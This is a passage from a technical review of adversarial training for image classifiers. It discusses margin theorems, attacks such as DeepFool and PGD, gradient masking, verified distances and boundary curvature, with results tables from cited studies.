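|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no attack | (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Gradient descent, ℓ∞ attack, c = 0.1 | (8, 3) | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| Gradient descent, ℓ∞ attack, c = 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Adam, no attack | (1, 1) | 0.530 | 0.375 |
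| Coordinate descent, no attack | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

As with the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) earlier, widening the ℓ∞ margin narrows the ℓ2 margin, and the effect grows with the budget. The ℓ∞ distance of the point (1/2, 1/2) stays at 0.5, while its ℓ2 distance falls from 0.671 to 0.5.

The final standard classifier already withstands the attack used in training. Its ℓ∞ margin of 0.417 exceeds the budget of 0.25, so its robust accuracy on these two points is 100% without any adversarial training. Adversarial training increases the ℓ∞ margin further but reduces the smallest ℓ2 margin by about a tenth.

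The last two rows of the table show that the boundary from standard training depends on the optimiser, so there is no single baseline. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately, tends to maximise the output margin relative to the largest weight. In a linear model, that ratio is the distance to the boundary, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. Maximising it turns the boundary in the opposite direction from training against an ℓ∞ attack. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises the ℓ∞ distance, according to earlier proofs cited by Soudry and colleagues. On these two points, it reaches the same boundary as ℓ∞ adversarial training without using any attack.

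The proof for Adam also idealises training by assuming infinitely small steps, a shrinking learning rate, and weights that converge in direction. But it is still a reason not to read too much into theorems about plain gradient descent, since engineers train most large networks with Adam or similar methods.

### Slow convergence, large budgets and alternating attacks

Training converges to the robust direction (1, 0), but very slowly. In the two-point example with c = 1/4, the first weight grows like 4 ln t. The second weight also grows, because it helps the point (1/2, 1/2), but only like 4 ln ln t. Their ratio, ln ln t / ln t, is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, so a model from any practical run would still give the second coordinate some weight. Feng and Paudice proved that the direction always converges at least this fast, up to a constant, and used the two points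 to show that no faster rate holds in general. They also proved that, for any budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still far from its minimum at the end.

These results assume that a straight boundary can separate the training inputs even after the attack. If the budget exceeds the largest achievable margin, no such boundary exists and the weights stop growing. Li and colleagues showed that adversarial training is then equivalent to standard training with a penalty on the size of the weights. For an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty applies to the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

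They also assume that the attacker finds the exact worst perturbation at every step. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, analyses a version in which the attacker and the model take full turns. The attacker perturbs the data against the current linear model, and the model then retrains completely on the perturbed data.

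Balcan and colleagues count a feature as non-robust if the perturbation budget is at least as large as the feature's average size. The attacker can then shift that average to zero or past it, so retraining reverses the sign of the feature's weight or drops the feature. The next attack shifts the average the other way. With enough non-robust features, the weights never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium classifier that ignores those features. In their simulation, the model trained by alternating between attack and retraining had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. In practice, adversarial training recomputes the attack after every small step, which is closer to the setting where convergence holds, but it finds the worst perturbation only approximately.

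### Budgets below and above the current margin

There is no formula for the final boundary of a deep network, but Ding and colleagues proved how a single training update changes the margin of a single input. Their theorem assumes that the update raises the lowest output margin an attacker can reach within the budget ε.

Suppose that an attacker with a change of size δ can lower an input's output margin to 3 − δ, so the boundary is at distance 3. There are three cases:

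- **ε = 3.** The lowest output margin within the budget is 0. If an update raises it, the boundary must now be further away than 3.
- **ε = 2.** The lowest output margin is 1. After a successful update, the attacker needs a change larger than 2 to bring it down to 1, and a still larger one to reach the boundary. The update has therefore raised a lower bound on the margin. The margin itself could still fall, for example from 3 to 2.5.
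- **ε = 5.** The lowest output margin is −2. An update might raise it to −1 while the boundary moves in from 3 to 2. The only distance certain to have grown is the one to the level −2, which lies beyond the boundary and so is an upper bound on the margin.

Adversarial training with a fixed budget therefore gives a useful guarantee only for inputs whose distance from the boundary is already at least that budget. The guarantee holds approximately for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It does not cover updates that help one input but harm another, which can happen because all inputs share the same weights.

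In 2018, Ding and colleagues tracked estimated ℓ2 margins for 500 CIFAR-10 training images. Adversarial training with a budget of 2.5 increased the average margin and pushed some margins beyond 2.5, but 37.8% of the images ended with margins below 0.05. So the network gained much of its average margin on images that were easy to begin with. Their own method, MMA training, which sets each image's budget to its current margin, up to a maximum, left 20.4% of the images below 0.05.

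Too large a budget can also make training fail entirely. With an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255, their network reached only 10.9% clean accuracy on the ten classes, about the level of guessing. When they raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the data, clean accuracy was 58.4% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.1%. The theorem offers a plausible explanation, since almost every margin is near zero early in training, so a large budget exceeds nearly all of them.

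### Non-linear networks

The closest counterpart to the maximum-margin theorem for non-linear networks concerns homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, summarise results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights of such a network converge in direction once it classifies the training data well enough. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

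minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y Φ(θ; x) ≥ 1 for every training example

where Φ is the network's output. Solving the problem means getting the largest output margin for a given size of weights.

This theorem does not guarantee a robust boundary, for two reasons. The first-order conditions can hold at a point that is not the best solution, and the optimisation problem concerns the output margin, which in a non-linear network does not determine the distance to the boundary.

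Proofs about particular cases reach opposite conclusions about robustness. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved that standard training by gradient flow finds robust solutions for shallow networks on clustered data, if the networks use a polynomial version of the ReLU activation. (ReLU itself sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.) Frei and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues found settings in which the limit of training is provably less robust than it could be. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) describes Frei and colleagues' result as showing that two-layer ReLU networks trained on clustered data generalise well but are not robust. Since clustered data appears in both the positive and the negative results, the activation function may determine the outcome. Real networks also often violate the homogeneity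 assumption, for instance by having bias terms in their later layers.

Smorodinsky and colleagues themselves studied a case in which standard training does head for the most robust boundary. Their network has two ReLU neurons and a single input number:

Φ(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

There are two training examples, x = −1 in the negative class and x = 1 in the positive class. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1.

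During training each neuron comes to respond to only one of the two examples. The boundary is then at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln t, where t is the number of training steps. With probability 1 over the random initialisation, the boundary therefore approaches 0 at the rate 1/ln t, so halving the remaining distance requires squaring the number of steps.

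They call this rate prohibitively slow, which is fair if the goal is the exact optimum, but the margin may still be good. If the numerator tends to 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the boundary is only about 0.04 from the centre after a million steps, and the margin is about 96% of its maximum. Slow final convergence therefore seems unlikely to explain why standard image networks have boundaries so close to their data. The settings in which training moves toward the wrong boundary are more likely explanations.

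### Learning robust features

Li and Li proved that adversarial training can move a non-linear network from a fragile solution to a robust one. In their model, an image consists of many noisy patches. A few patches contain a strong robust feature of the image's class, such as a cat's ear, and the others contain a weak non-robust feature, such as a faint texture. The ℓ∞ budget is large enough to replace the non-robust feature with that of another class, but too small to erase the robust one. The network has two layers and applies the same filters to every patch.

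They proved that standard training produces a network that fits the training data perfectly and classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but misclassifies nearly all of them under attack. The attack swaps the non-robust features and requires no knowledge of the network's weights. Adversarial training produces a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly under every attack within the budget. This theorem guarantees margins around new inputs, whereas the linear theorems place the boundary relative to the training points.

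The proof tracks the network's weights on the robust and non-robust features. Early in training, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square times the sum of the cubed strengths of its feature across the patches. In one of Li and Li's simulations, an image has a single robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the non-robust weight grows faster, and the squared term quickly widens its lead. Once the network classifies the training data well, the loss is close to zero and learning nearly stops, while the network still barely uses the robust feature.

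Adversarial training begins the same way, because the attack in the proof takes one step along the network's gradient, and that gradient is tiny at first. The attack grows with the non-robust weight. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, the attacker can cancel a patch of strength 1 but must leave 0.8 of a patch of strength 2. The non-robust weight therefore stalls, while the robust weight keeps growing and eventually overtakes it. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about the 150th pass through the data and then began to rise.

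This proof is the clearest theoretical support for the first claim, that robust training improves a classifier in general, but it depends heavily on its data model. Every image contains a robust feature that identifies its class by itself, so a network can give up the non-robust features without losing clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues did lose clean accuracy. The proof covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack, and Li and Li name deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as open problems.

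The assumption that the network can learn every training image robustly also fails. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) robustly trained models of each network design using six methods, with ten random seeds per method, and evaluated each model at its peak robust accuracy. Every model of MobileNet-V2, a small network, misclassified the same 8,979 training images, compared with 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. The drop suggests that many of these images contain robust features that a small network cannot represent.

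Lee and Chung then analysed a two-layer network that can detect only one of two robust features and is trained on labels from a larger "teacher" network that can detect both. If the teacher gives high-confidence labels to images that contain only the feature the smaller network can't detect, the smaller network memorises the noise in those images, and this noise eventually overpowers the robust feature it had learned. Training a network to be robust on inputs beyond its capacity can therefore undo some of its robustness on others.

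### A proof in which clean accuracy falls

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives a case where wider margins accompany more errors on unmodified inputs. The inputs of the two classes follow overlapping normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same variances. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is smaller than the length of μ.

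If the coordinates are independent, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack gives each coordinate the weight

mean / (variance + τ)

where τ is zero without an attack and rises with the budget. Without an attack, a coordinate with a tiny mean can still earn a large weight if it hardly varies. As τ grows, the variances matter less and the weights follow the means.

In this example, the first coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The table compares the best classifier without an attack to the best one for an ℓ2 budget of 0.54, where τ = 1. The distances are averages in which misclassified inputs have negative distance.

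| | Best without attack | Best under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 20) | (0.5, 0.198) |
| Average ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Error rate on unmodified inputs | 1.3% | 14% |
| Error rate under attack | 99.5% | 31% |

The average distance to the boundary has quadrupled, and the clean error rate is eleven times as high. A better training method could not avoid this trade-off, because each classifier is the best possible one for its purpose. When there is no attack, the best classifier relies mainly on the second coordinate, a non-robust feature.

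Training against an ℓ2 attack left the boundary of a linear model in place when the training data were separable, but it rotates the boundary here because the classes overlap. Robust training now acts like a penalty of strength τ on the weights, as in the case of Li and colleagues where the budget is too large. If all the variances are equal, the weights are proportional to the means with or without the attack, so robust training does not reduce standard accuracy.

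Kumano's theorems concern a simplified transformer with linear attention. It trains on many classification tasks, each with its own random rotation of the inputs. For a new task, it receives a few labelled examples in its input and must classify another input without changing its weights. If the transformer has enough layers and is trained adversarially, its error under attack on new tasks approaches the lowest possible level as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow. Standard training never reaches that level when the informative coordinates have different variances, even with unlimited data.

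Kumano also proved that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy in this setting, and that the drop persists even with infinitely many tasks and examples. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier proved a similar trade-off for linear models. Kumano's main theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights. A separate proof shows that gradient flow finds them, but only for two layers and with most of the weights held fixed.

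Real transformers use softmax attention, and photographs do not follow normal distributions with shared means and variances. Kumano still found the predicted pattern in six-layer softmax transformers on two-class tasks made from photographs of classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop within the variation between runs.

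## Measured distances from images to the boundary

To find where adversarial training puts the boundary of a working image classifier, researchers have to measure the distance from individual images to the boundary, in a space of thousands of dimensions. Proofs about small models can't establish this. Researchers usually measure the distance with an attack, and a weak attack can make the boundary look further away than it is.

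### DeepFool

Much of the evidence comes from an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in *DeepFool*. The attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit. The size of the change DeepFool finds can therefore serve as an estimate of the input-space margin.

For two classes, let f be a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. DeepFool repeats three steps:

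1. Compute the score f and its gradient ∇f, the list of slopes in each coordinate, at the current point.
2. Treat the classifier as linear with that gradient. The boundary would then be at ℓ2 distance |f|/‖∇f‖, and the shortest step to it would be −f∇f/‖∇f‖².
3. Take that step. Stop if the prediction has changed, and otherwise start again from the new point.

The result is the sum of the steps, multiplied by 1.02 to cross the boundary, because the steps often end on it. For a linear classifier, one round gives the exact distance. The deep networks in the 2015 experiments usually needed fewer than three rounds.

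With more than two classes, the algorithm makes this calculation for every rival class and steps towards the nearest boundary. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 6 points and "lorry" by 4, and these leads have slopes of 5 and 2. The estimated distances are 6/5 = 1.2 and 4/2 = 2, so the algorithm steps towards "dog", although "lorry" has the higher score. The ℓ∞ version divides the lead by the sum of its absolute slopes along each coordinate and moves every coordinate by the same amount.

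On a curved boundary, DeepFool can miss the nearest point. Suppose the boundary is the oval x₁² + 4x₂² = 4, the score is 4 − x₁² − 4x₂², and the input is (1, 0), which is inside the oval. The score there is 3 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so DeepFool moves 1.5 to the right, leaves the oval and stops. The boundary is 1 away in that direction, and the nearest point on the oval, (1.33, 0.75), is 0.82 away.

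Every attack gives only an upper bound on an image's distance to the boundary, because it may miss a closer crossing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may not find the smallest change to the image that crosses the boundary.

DeepFool was still a large improvement on the fast gradient sign method. For one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the length of the image, compared with 12% for the fast gradient sign method and 2.4% for the much slower optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues. The 12% figure is somewhat unfair, since it comes from a single step size large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. A crude attack can also make a defence look better than it is. When the researchers trained this network further on images produced by the fast gradient sign method, that method overstated the gain in robustness and missed an initial loss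 that DeepFool detected.

After five passes of further training on images generated by DeepFool, the average distance from images to the CIFAR-10 network's boundary had grown by about 40%, and the network's error on unmodified test images had fallen slightly, from 11.5% to 11.2%. Training on the larger fast-gradient changes instead raised that error to 21.2%. This is early but weak evidence that wider margins help in general, because DeepFool both generated the training images and measured the distances.

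### Gradient masking

When the measured distance grows, either the boundary has moved or the attack has become worse at finding it. DeepFool and PGD both follow the gradients of the model's scores, so both can miss a boundary right next to the image if those gradients are zero or misleading. This is called gradient masking, and it raises measured robustness even though training has neither widened the margins nor moved the failures elsewhere.

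Gradient masking can happen by accident. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports that when networks were trained far beyond the point of lowest test loss, the loss gradient at inputs away from the boundary became tiny, and the computer often rounded it to zero. This made the fast gradient sign method much less useful for locating the boundary.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) suspected that adversarial training worked by masking. They took an undefended MNIST network and moved each test image towards an adversarial example for it, in steps of 0.05, until the network changed its prediction. They then repeated this along the same line with a second network. The difference between the ℓ2 distances at which the two networks changed their predictions is the gap between their boundaries in that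 direction.

The average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32 when both networks were undefended and 0.63 when the second had been adversarially trained. The first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, so even if the second boundary was always further away, a change of about 2.3 would cross both on average. The attack used changes of length 5, and adversarial examples made for the undefended network still fooled the defended one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had not significantly moved the boundary.

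That conclusion probably applies only to a weak form of adversarial training, because the paper refers to the single-step version of Goodfellow and colleagues, which gives no resistance to PGD at large budgets. The gap is also an absolute difference, so it doesn't show which boundary was further from the image.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

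One of the seven defences replaced each pixel value with a row of switches. With ten switches, a brightness of 0.66 turns on the first six. A tiny change in brightness usually flips no switch, though a slightly larger one does. The slope is therefore usually zero, and gradient attacks can't use it to choose how to change the pixel. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but treated each switch as a smooth ramp when computing slopes. The defence's inventors had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved without the switches.

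Other defences made the slopes random, for example by resizing each image by a random amount, and the attack averaged the slopes over many random draws. A third group passed the image through a long chain of computations in which the slopes shrank towards zero or grew very large. The attack replaced this chain with a simpler approximation or rewrote the problem to avoid it.

Gradient masking often leaves signs. A single-step attack may succeed more often than a multi-step one, or an attack without access to the gradients more often than one with it. Random search may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Accuracy may stay above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit, although such an attack should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues judged that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training does not mask gradients, and noted that Mądry and colleagues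 had run all of these checks. Passing them is not proof, however, because a better attack may still exist.

### Exact distances in a small network

A proof removes this doubt because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier, a program that can prove claims about every possible input, to find distances to within 0.001. Suppose an attack succeeds with a change of 0.20. The verifier then checks whether any change of at most 0.10 also succeeds. If none does, the distance is between 0.10 and 0.20, and the next check is at 0.15. If one does, the verifier returns an example, and the distance to that example becomes the new upper limit.

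The verifier is so slow that the experiment had to use a tiny MNIST network with 72 hidden neurons, which still reached 97% accuracy. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong digits, it searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that made the network predict that digit. The search was run after standard training and again after Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. It finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases, and in those the average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

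The boundary had therefore moved, and no future attack can change that result for these images. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 35 cases are a selection. The verifier finished on only 38 of the 90 cases for the standard network. Across all 90 cases, the best upper bounds average 0.061 for the standard network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a ratio of 3.3. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the boundary closer, by 12.8% on average.

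The repeated gradient attack that supplied the starting points overestimated the exact distances by about 12% on average. The error was similar on both networks, so the attack alone would have given nearly the same ratio. For some images, however, the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's estimate. Estimates from a good attack therefore seem adequate for comparing averages, at least on a small network, but less reliable for single images.

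### Distances over the course of training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the distance from images to the boundary as networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. After every pass through the data, they used DeepFool to estimate this distance for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

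Under standard training, the average distance to the boundary jumped after the first pass through the training data and then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. It was still falling when the error rates had almost stopped changing. Distances were about the same for test and training images, and both fell even while the test error was improving. Mickisch and colleagues report this pattern for all three datasets, although their paper contains no CIFAR-10 graphs.

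This goes against the intuition behind large-margin methods, that a network generalises by moving its boundary away from the data. It doesn't contradict Soudry and colleagues' theorem, which concerns linear models.

The measured fall in distance probably understates the real one. DeepFool gives an upper bound, which could also fall if the attack got better at finding a boundary that hadn't moved, but long training tends to weaken gradient attacks. Overfitting is not a good explanation for the fall, because the test error was falling too. The networks were also large enough to have wider margins, as the same designs kept the boundary much further away under adversarial training.

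Mickisch and colleagues ran adversarial training only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, replacing half of each batch of images with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the boundary declined only slightly after the first pass. On MNIST, it rose a little during training, and the ℓ2 distance was nearly twice that of the standard network. This agrees with Paiton and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10.

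The networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but ℓ2 distances also grew. In Feng and Paudice's two-point example, the smallest ℓ2 margin shrank, probably because standard training had already brought the linear model close to the largest possible ℓ2 margin. These deep networks were far from that limit, so both distances could increase. The gain in ℓ2 distance modestly supports the first claim, because the networks had not trained against ℓ2 attacks.

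Average distances hide the misclassified images, which were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. The boundary kept approaching them under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them. An image that the network has just begun to classify correctly is then still very close to the boundary. Under adversarial training, the boundary stayed away from correctly classified images while it continued to approach misclassified ones.

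### Distances in different directions

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) restricted DeepFool to chosen sets of directions, because the smallest distance to the boundary doesn't by itself show which features of an image a network uses. The margin in each set is the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the prediction using only those directions.

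The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the class and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test input correctly. The table gives the median margins for this network and for logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained on the same kind of data.

| Directions that the attack may use | Deep network | Logistic regression |
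|---|---|---|
| The one informative direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 uninformative directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| 3 random directions among the uninformative ones | 102 | 193 |
| 3 random directions among all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a network creates a boundary only along features that help it tell the classes apart, and is approximately invariant in all other directions. The contrast between 2.5 and 102 slightly overstates the support for this view, because an attack confined to three directions has few ways to succeed. When all 99 uninformative directions were available, the median margin was only 12.4. Even the linear classifier was not fully invariant, because in a finite sample some noise correlates with the class by chance.

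Nobody knows in advance which directions in a photograph are informative, so the researchers sorted directions by frequency using the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine alternations between neighbouring pixels. The researchers moved a small window from low to high frequencies and measured the margin within each window.

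On MNIST and ImageNet, standard networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were much more even, which suggests the network used features across the whole frequency range, including fine patterns that people may not see. When the researchers replaced the wave patterns with random directions, the differences disappeared. This is consistent with the table, because a random set of directions usually mixes informative and uninformative ones.

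The pattern could still come from the design of the networks rather than the data. To test this, researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the large and small margins also changed places, though the reversal was not exact. On CIFAR-10, the swap made no obvious difference because the margins were already nearly even.

A second test removed the high frequencies from all CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only a 16-by-16 block of the 32-by-32 frequencies. A network trained on these filtered images had very large margins at high frequencies. A network already trained on the full images lost its high-frequency boundaries after a few more passes over the filtered images.

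In a related experiment, a network learned from a mixture of images with only low frequencies and images with only high ones. After 30 more passes over the low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on the high-frequency images fell from 57.3% to 10.0%, which is chance level, and the corresponding boundaries disappeared. The boundaries returned when training resumed on the full mixture. Training seems to maintain a boundary only while the data contain a feature that supports it.

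These controls are strong evidence that the data shape the margins, but they are less conclusive about whether every small margin marks a useful feature. In the NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *Hold me tight!*, one reviewer asked whether DeepFool's error might itself depend on how informative a direction is, and still had some concerns about confounding factors after the researchers replied. Another regretted that the tests on real images used only one way of choosing directions. DeepFool was also not restricted to valid pixel values, so some of the largest margins may be distances to points that are not possible images.

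### High frequencies under adversarial training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then repeated the measurements after adversarial training with ℓ2 PGD. Margins grew on all three datasets and grew most at high frequencies. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

| Dataset and network | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
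|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1 | 93.0% | 82.9% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 76.2% | 57.9% | 35.2% |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the energy (squared size) of the attacks was in the low frequencies throughout training. This rules out the explanation that the attacks used high frequencies and training pushed the boundary out of their reach. On ImageNet, the standard network's high-frequency margin already far exceeded the size of the changes used in training, so an attack confined to those frequencies would have failed.

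Adversarial training therefore moved the boundary furthest in directions where the training had hardly moved the images. A second artificial dataset, with two informative directions, suggests how this can happen. Along the first, a small gap separated the classes, and a flat boundary was enough. Along the second, the classes alternated in wide bands, so a network that relied on it needed a boundary with many folds. When the feature along the first direction was smaller than 0.2, the network barely used it and relied on the bands. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the flat boundary, and its margin along the banded direction became very large. Test accuracy was 100% before and after the switch.

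A small shift of the training points in one direction drastically changed the boundary in another. Adversarial perturbations may have a similar effect in photographs, spoiling a combination of low- and high-frequency features so that the network drops the high-frequency part. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but the artificial data only show that it is possible. The results on swapped-frequency images support the idea that the data play a role. When the attacker's budget was adjusted to match the swap, the energy of the attacks on CIFAR-10 moved to the high frequencies, and the pattern of margins after adversarial training also reversed.

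The boundary can also change very locally. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% test accuracy, chose 100 training images and replaced each with its DeepFool version, keeping the correct label. After a little more training, the boundary was much further from these 100 images in the directions of the original attacks. The boundary had changed little for 1,000 other training images, and test accuracy was still 90%.

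On its own, this result would favour the view that robust training only repairs the places it attacks. Full adversarial training, which perturbs the whole training set, has a broader effect. Its wider margins extended to new images from the same dataset, with very similar frequency margins for training and test images. Many of the test images still had a boundary within the perturbation budget, as the robust accuracies in the table show.

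### Whether ignoring a direction is a gain

A large margin in some direction means that the network is not very sensitive to changes in that direction. This is desirable if those changes are noise, but if they carry information about the class, the network has become more stable by discarding some of that information.

On the original CIFAR-10 test images, DenseNet-121 reached 93.0% accuracy after standard training and 89.7% after training only on low frequencies. High frequencies therefore contained some useful information, but the network lost little accuracy without them. The network trained on low frequencies also did well on images with the high frequencies removed, where the standard network's accuracy was only 27%.

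Adversarial training lowered the same design's clean accuracy by about 10 points, three times as much, so insensitivity to high frequencies is unlikely to account for the whole loss. The network may also have stopped using some low-frequency features, or it may have fit the data worse overall because the training task was harder. Distance measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, because they measure how far an image can move in a given direction before the network's answer changes, but not whether the unchanged answer is still correct.

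A large margin at some frequencies is poor evidence that those frequencies contain no useful information. On MNIST, standard networks have large margins at high frequencies and classify over 99% of test digits correctly. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies and trained a new network on what was left, it classified 98.7% of the filtered test digits correctly. The high frequencies therefore contain enough information to recognise almost every digit, but the standard networks had not used it.

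## Measured curvature, thickness and neighbouring classes

Two networks can have decision boundaries that are equally far from an image but curve differently. The curvature affects how many other directions lead to a nearby error, and some researchers think adversarial training works by flattening the boundary.

### Curvature and its sign

When each image consists of 3,072 numbers, the decision boundary is a surface with 3,071 dimensions. At any point, the surface bends in each direction like a circle of some radius, and the curvature in that direction is one divided by that radius. A flat surface has zero curvature. The principal curvatures at a point are the curvatures in a set of perpendicular directions that includes the directions of greatest and least curvature. The mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures.

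Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as a sphere around the image would, and negative where it bends away.

Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.2 from an image, and an attacker moves at 45° to the shortest path. If the boundary is flat, the attacker reaches it after moving 0.28. If it is a sphere of radius 0.2 centred on the image, its curvature is 5 and the attacker reaches it after moving 0.2 in any direction. If the errors instead fill a ball of radius 0.2 on the far side of the nearest point, the curvature is −5 and the attacker misses the ball, because any path at more than 30° to the shortest one does.

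Positive curvature at the nearest boundary point cannot exceed 5, because a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer, but negative curvature has no such limit.

### Pockets, tilts, dents and large regions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. In one test, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero.

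This contrast is weak evidence for pockets, because it also appeared in their linear classifier, whose boundaries are flat. Adversarial changes averaging 0.062 per pixel made that classifier misclassify every digit, while Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused errors on only 5%. Ford and colleagues' calculation showed that a flat boundary in many dimensions is enough to produce such a gap.

Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the boundary is tilted. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) describes this as leaning away from the maximum-margin position and towards the thin sheet on which the data lie. If the two classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a linear classifier with weights (1, 0) puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from each point. Weights of (1, 10) give both points the same scores, so the classifier is still right on both, but the boundary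 is now only 0.10 away, which makes the classifier very easy to attack even though the boundary is perfectly flat.

Shamir and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the decision boundary lies close to the data and has small dents that put each training image on the correct side. Adversarial examples would then lie just off the manifold of natural images.

Alternatively, the errors near an image may form a large, continuous region that an attacker can reach in many directions. If so, an attacker whose best direction is blocked should have to go only slightly farther in the next best direction to reach an error.

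### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues tested this by searching for the shortest ℓ2 change that altered a network's prediction, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. They required every altered image to have valid pixel values. Tramèr and colleagues also counted perpendicular adversarial directions in 2017, but they clipped invalid pixels afterwards. When Paiton and colleagues checked that procedure on 100 images, no two of the clipped directions were still perpendicular.

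The main experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that all the networks classified correctly. It compared standard training with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives accuracy after a change of a given size along the first or tenth direction.

| Size of change | Standard, 1st direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
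|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% | 10.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% | 0% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% | 0% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.7% | 0% | 17.3% |

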